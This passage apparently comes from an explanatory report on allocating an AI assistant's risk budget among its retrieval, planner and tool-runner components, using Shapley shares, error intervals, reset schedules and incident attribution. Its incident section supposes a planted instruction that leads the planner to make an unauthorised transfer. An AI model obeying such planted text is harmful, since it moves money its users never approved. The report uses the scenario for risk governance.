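| Value-at-risk, one scenario | 1.9% | 62.6% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
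| Value-at-risk, averaged over nearby scenarios | 11.8% | 76.5% | 9.8% | 1.9% |
| Expected shortfall | 11.6% | 80.8% | 6.0% | 1.6% |

A single scenario more than triples the share of fire and crop. In one test, Guo and colleagues removed 1,000 arbitrary scenarios, which changed the one-scenario shares a lot but hardly changed the shares under the other rules. Under the least stable of those other rules, the share of storm and flood went from 88.98% to 88.85%. In a second test, they replaced the five worst scenarios with copies of the sixth worst. The shares under some rules that concentrate on extreme losses then changed by more than they would if the company switched from 95% to 99% expected shortfall. Expected shortfall was stable in both tests.

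The assistant's harm function uses averages over all tasks, so its shares don't depend on one bad day. If the owners instead limited harm in the worst 5% of months, five years of records would give them only three months to calculate shares from.

### Carrying error into shares and limits

The assistant's shares do contain measurement error from the replacement experiment. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) gives the variance of a share as a weighted sum of the variances and covariances of the differences behind it. Assume, as before, that each total has an independent standard error of 10%. Retrieval's share puts a weight of 1/3 on the totals for A, BC and ABC, and 1/6 on the other four, so its variance is

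(1² + 4.2² + 10²)/9 + (2² + 1² + 6² + 2²)/36 = 14.4

Retrieval's share is 31 points, with a standard error of √14.4 = 3.8 points and a 95% interval of 23.6 to 38.4. The tool runner's share is 22 points, with an interval of 14.2 to 29.8. Retrieval's with-and-without contribution of 58 points is less certain, with an interval of 37 to 79, because it comes from a single subtraction.

The intervals for retrieval and the tool runner overlap, but the owners can still tell which share is larger. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026), which applies Shapley values to the inputs of prediction models, points out that the extremes of two intervals may require different errors in the same data. It recommends calculating the difference between two shares under the same errors. For the assistant, that difference is half of (10 − 10 + 60 − 42), or 9 points. The total of 100, which has the largest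 error, cancels out, and the interval for the difference is 1.7 to 16.3. Treating the two shares as independent would give an interval of −1.8 to 19.8 and wrongly suggest that the ranking is in doubt.

If every configuration uses the same tasks, the errors are no longer independent. The owners can *resample* the tasks instead. They draw a new set at random from the tasks they ran, allowing repeats, and recalculate all the totals and shares. After a thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results for each share gives its interval.

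Limits need a margin for the same error. If a measured total has a standard error of 10%, it must be no higher than 51.5 for the owners to be 95% confident that the true total is below 60. With the repair costs used earlier, the cheapest plan for reaching 51.5 costs 38.0 points a month instead of 28.6. Running four times as many tests would halve the error, which would raise the target to 55.4 and cut the cost to 33.5. The extra tests are worth running if they cost less than the 4.5 points a month they save.

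### When to reset the limits

A limit goes out of date when the system or its attackers change. Suppose all three teams exactly meet the fault-level limits from the cheapest plan. If attackers then found a technique that doubled the interaction term for retrieval and the planner, the assistant would cause about 74 points of harm even though every team still met its limits.

Frequent resets avoid this but can discourage repairs. Suppose the planner's team can make a one-off repair for 200 points, which lowers its charge by 40 points a month until the next reset, when the owners adopt the repaired version as the new baseline. The team needs five months to recover the 200 points. With yearly resets, a team that makes the repair just after a reset saves 480 points. With quarterly resets it saves at most 120, so it won't make the repair, although the company would benefit for as long as the planner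 is in use.

Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analysed how an enterprise weighs higher rewards for good results now against more ambitious targets later. *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) estimated how much the effect reduced sales at a large Chilean drinks company. In about half of the company's sales units, supervisors set each salesperson's goals, and some supervisors raised goals much more than others did after good results. In August 2016 the company moved everyone to one published formula, so the ratchet became weaker for some salespeople and stronger for others. Weakening it by one standard deviation raised sales by 19% on average. Going from no ratchet to some reduced sales twice as much as going from an average ratchet to a strong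 one.

The formula didn't remove the ratchet. It set each month's goal as the sum of 25% of the previous month's sales, 15% and 10% of sales in the two months before that, and 50% of sales in the same month a year earlier, so each extra sale raised later goals by a total of one sale within a year. Bojilov and colleagues found that, under this formula, a salesperson's daily sales were 18% lower just after they passed the monthly goal than when they were below 80% of it.

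Senior managers may respond differently. *The Ratchet Effect* used annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 and found that companies raised targets after good results. But managers who had done well found their next targets easier, especially where the company could make credible long-term commitments. Teams may therefore tolerate resets if they trust the owners not to take away all the benefit of a repair.

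Rules for AI developers already separate lighter evaluations from full assessments. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, developers run the lighter evaluations at chosen trigger points and a full assessment before release. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that they must repeat the assessment at least every 12 months, or sooner if there is concern that their framework is inadequate. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set a shorter interval of three to six months for risk reports, according to *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*.

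The assistant's owners could similarly test the complete system after every release but change the limits only once a year, on a date announced in advance. They should change the limits earlier only in response to an event that no team can cause by improving its component, such as a new interaction or a total above 60.

### What a reviewer should check

Someone outside the three teams should review the figures before the owners use them. The table lists five warning signs.

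| Finding | What it may show | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The shares don't sum to a newly measured total | The rule doesn't add up, the tests left out an interaction, or the system has changed | Compare the gap with the measurement error, then rerun the joint configurations |
| Two components change rank when the reviewer resamples the tasks | The difference is smaller than the error | Run more tests, or treat the shares as equal |
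| A share is negative | The component is a safeguard, its faults hide another component's, or the estimate is noisy | Check the reference version and the interval |
| Nobody has tested a combination | The calculated total may be too low | Test it, or keep a reserve for it |
| An incident doesn't fit any listed interaction | A term is wrong, or a component is missing from the list | Reproduce the incident and measure the term again |

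Shares can pass the first check and still be noisy. A negative share can also be a sign of an unsuitable risk measure. One measure that Guo and colleagues tried gave storm and flood 199% of the capital and the other three lines negative shares. It put nearly all its weight on a few extreme storm scenarios, and in some of them the other lines lost less than usual.

For the fourth check, the reviewer needs to know which base model each test used. Liu found that the interference between an agent's parts reversed when a 70-billion-parameter model replaced an 8-billion-parameter one. After the base model changes, the reviewer should treat every joint configuration as untested.

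### Learning from an incident

After an incident, the owners have to explain it and then decide whether it changes the budget. Suppose a planted instruction leads to an unauthorised transfer, and a fault-free version of any one component would have stopped it. Each component's Shapley share of this incident is a third. This doesn't justify changing the shares of 31, 47 and 22, because those are averages over all incidents, including many that involved only one component.

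An incident is a reason to revise the budget if the harm function doesn't allow for it. For example, one confirmed case of retrieved text reaching the tool runner without passing through the planner would show that the zero interaction term for retrieval and the tool runner is wrong. A high monthly incident count is weaker evidence. If each point is one independent incident and the owners expect 60 a month, they will see 75 or more in about one month in 30 by chance. Three such months in a row would be a good reason to remeasure the totals.

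If harm stays above the forecast, the owners can divide the gap among the forecast's inputs. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, do this for bank losses by replacing predicted values with actual ones and averaging each input's effect over all the orders in which the values could be replaced. Suppose the assistant's owners predicted 10 unauthorised transfers per million tasks and counted 40, because there were twice as many planted instructions as expected and the planner obeyed twice the expected fraction of them. The method attributes 15 of the 30 extra transfers to the wrong assumption about attackers and 15 to the planner, so only half of the excess concerns the planner's team.

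Some of the actual values may be missing. A bank learns how much it loses on a default only if the borrower defaults, so for other loans Mei and Lin keep the predicted loss and attribute no gap to it. Similarly, if the planner issues no harmful orders for a month, there is no record of whether the tool runner would have asked for confirmation, and so no evidence that it has improved.

Finding the cause can be difficult when several releases overlap. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less. Each affected different users at different times, so they looked like a general but inconsistent decline.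 Anthropic's tests didn't reproduce the problems at first.

The bug arose where three parts of the product meet. Code reviews and automated tests missed it, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause. It later removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed that the instruction to write less reduced performance by 3%. These faults affected quality rather than safety, but the company's response also suits a risk budget. It reversed the three changes, then committed to running broad tests on every change to those instructions and to releasing risky changes gradually.
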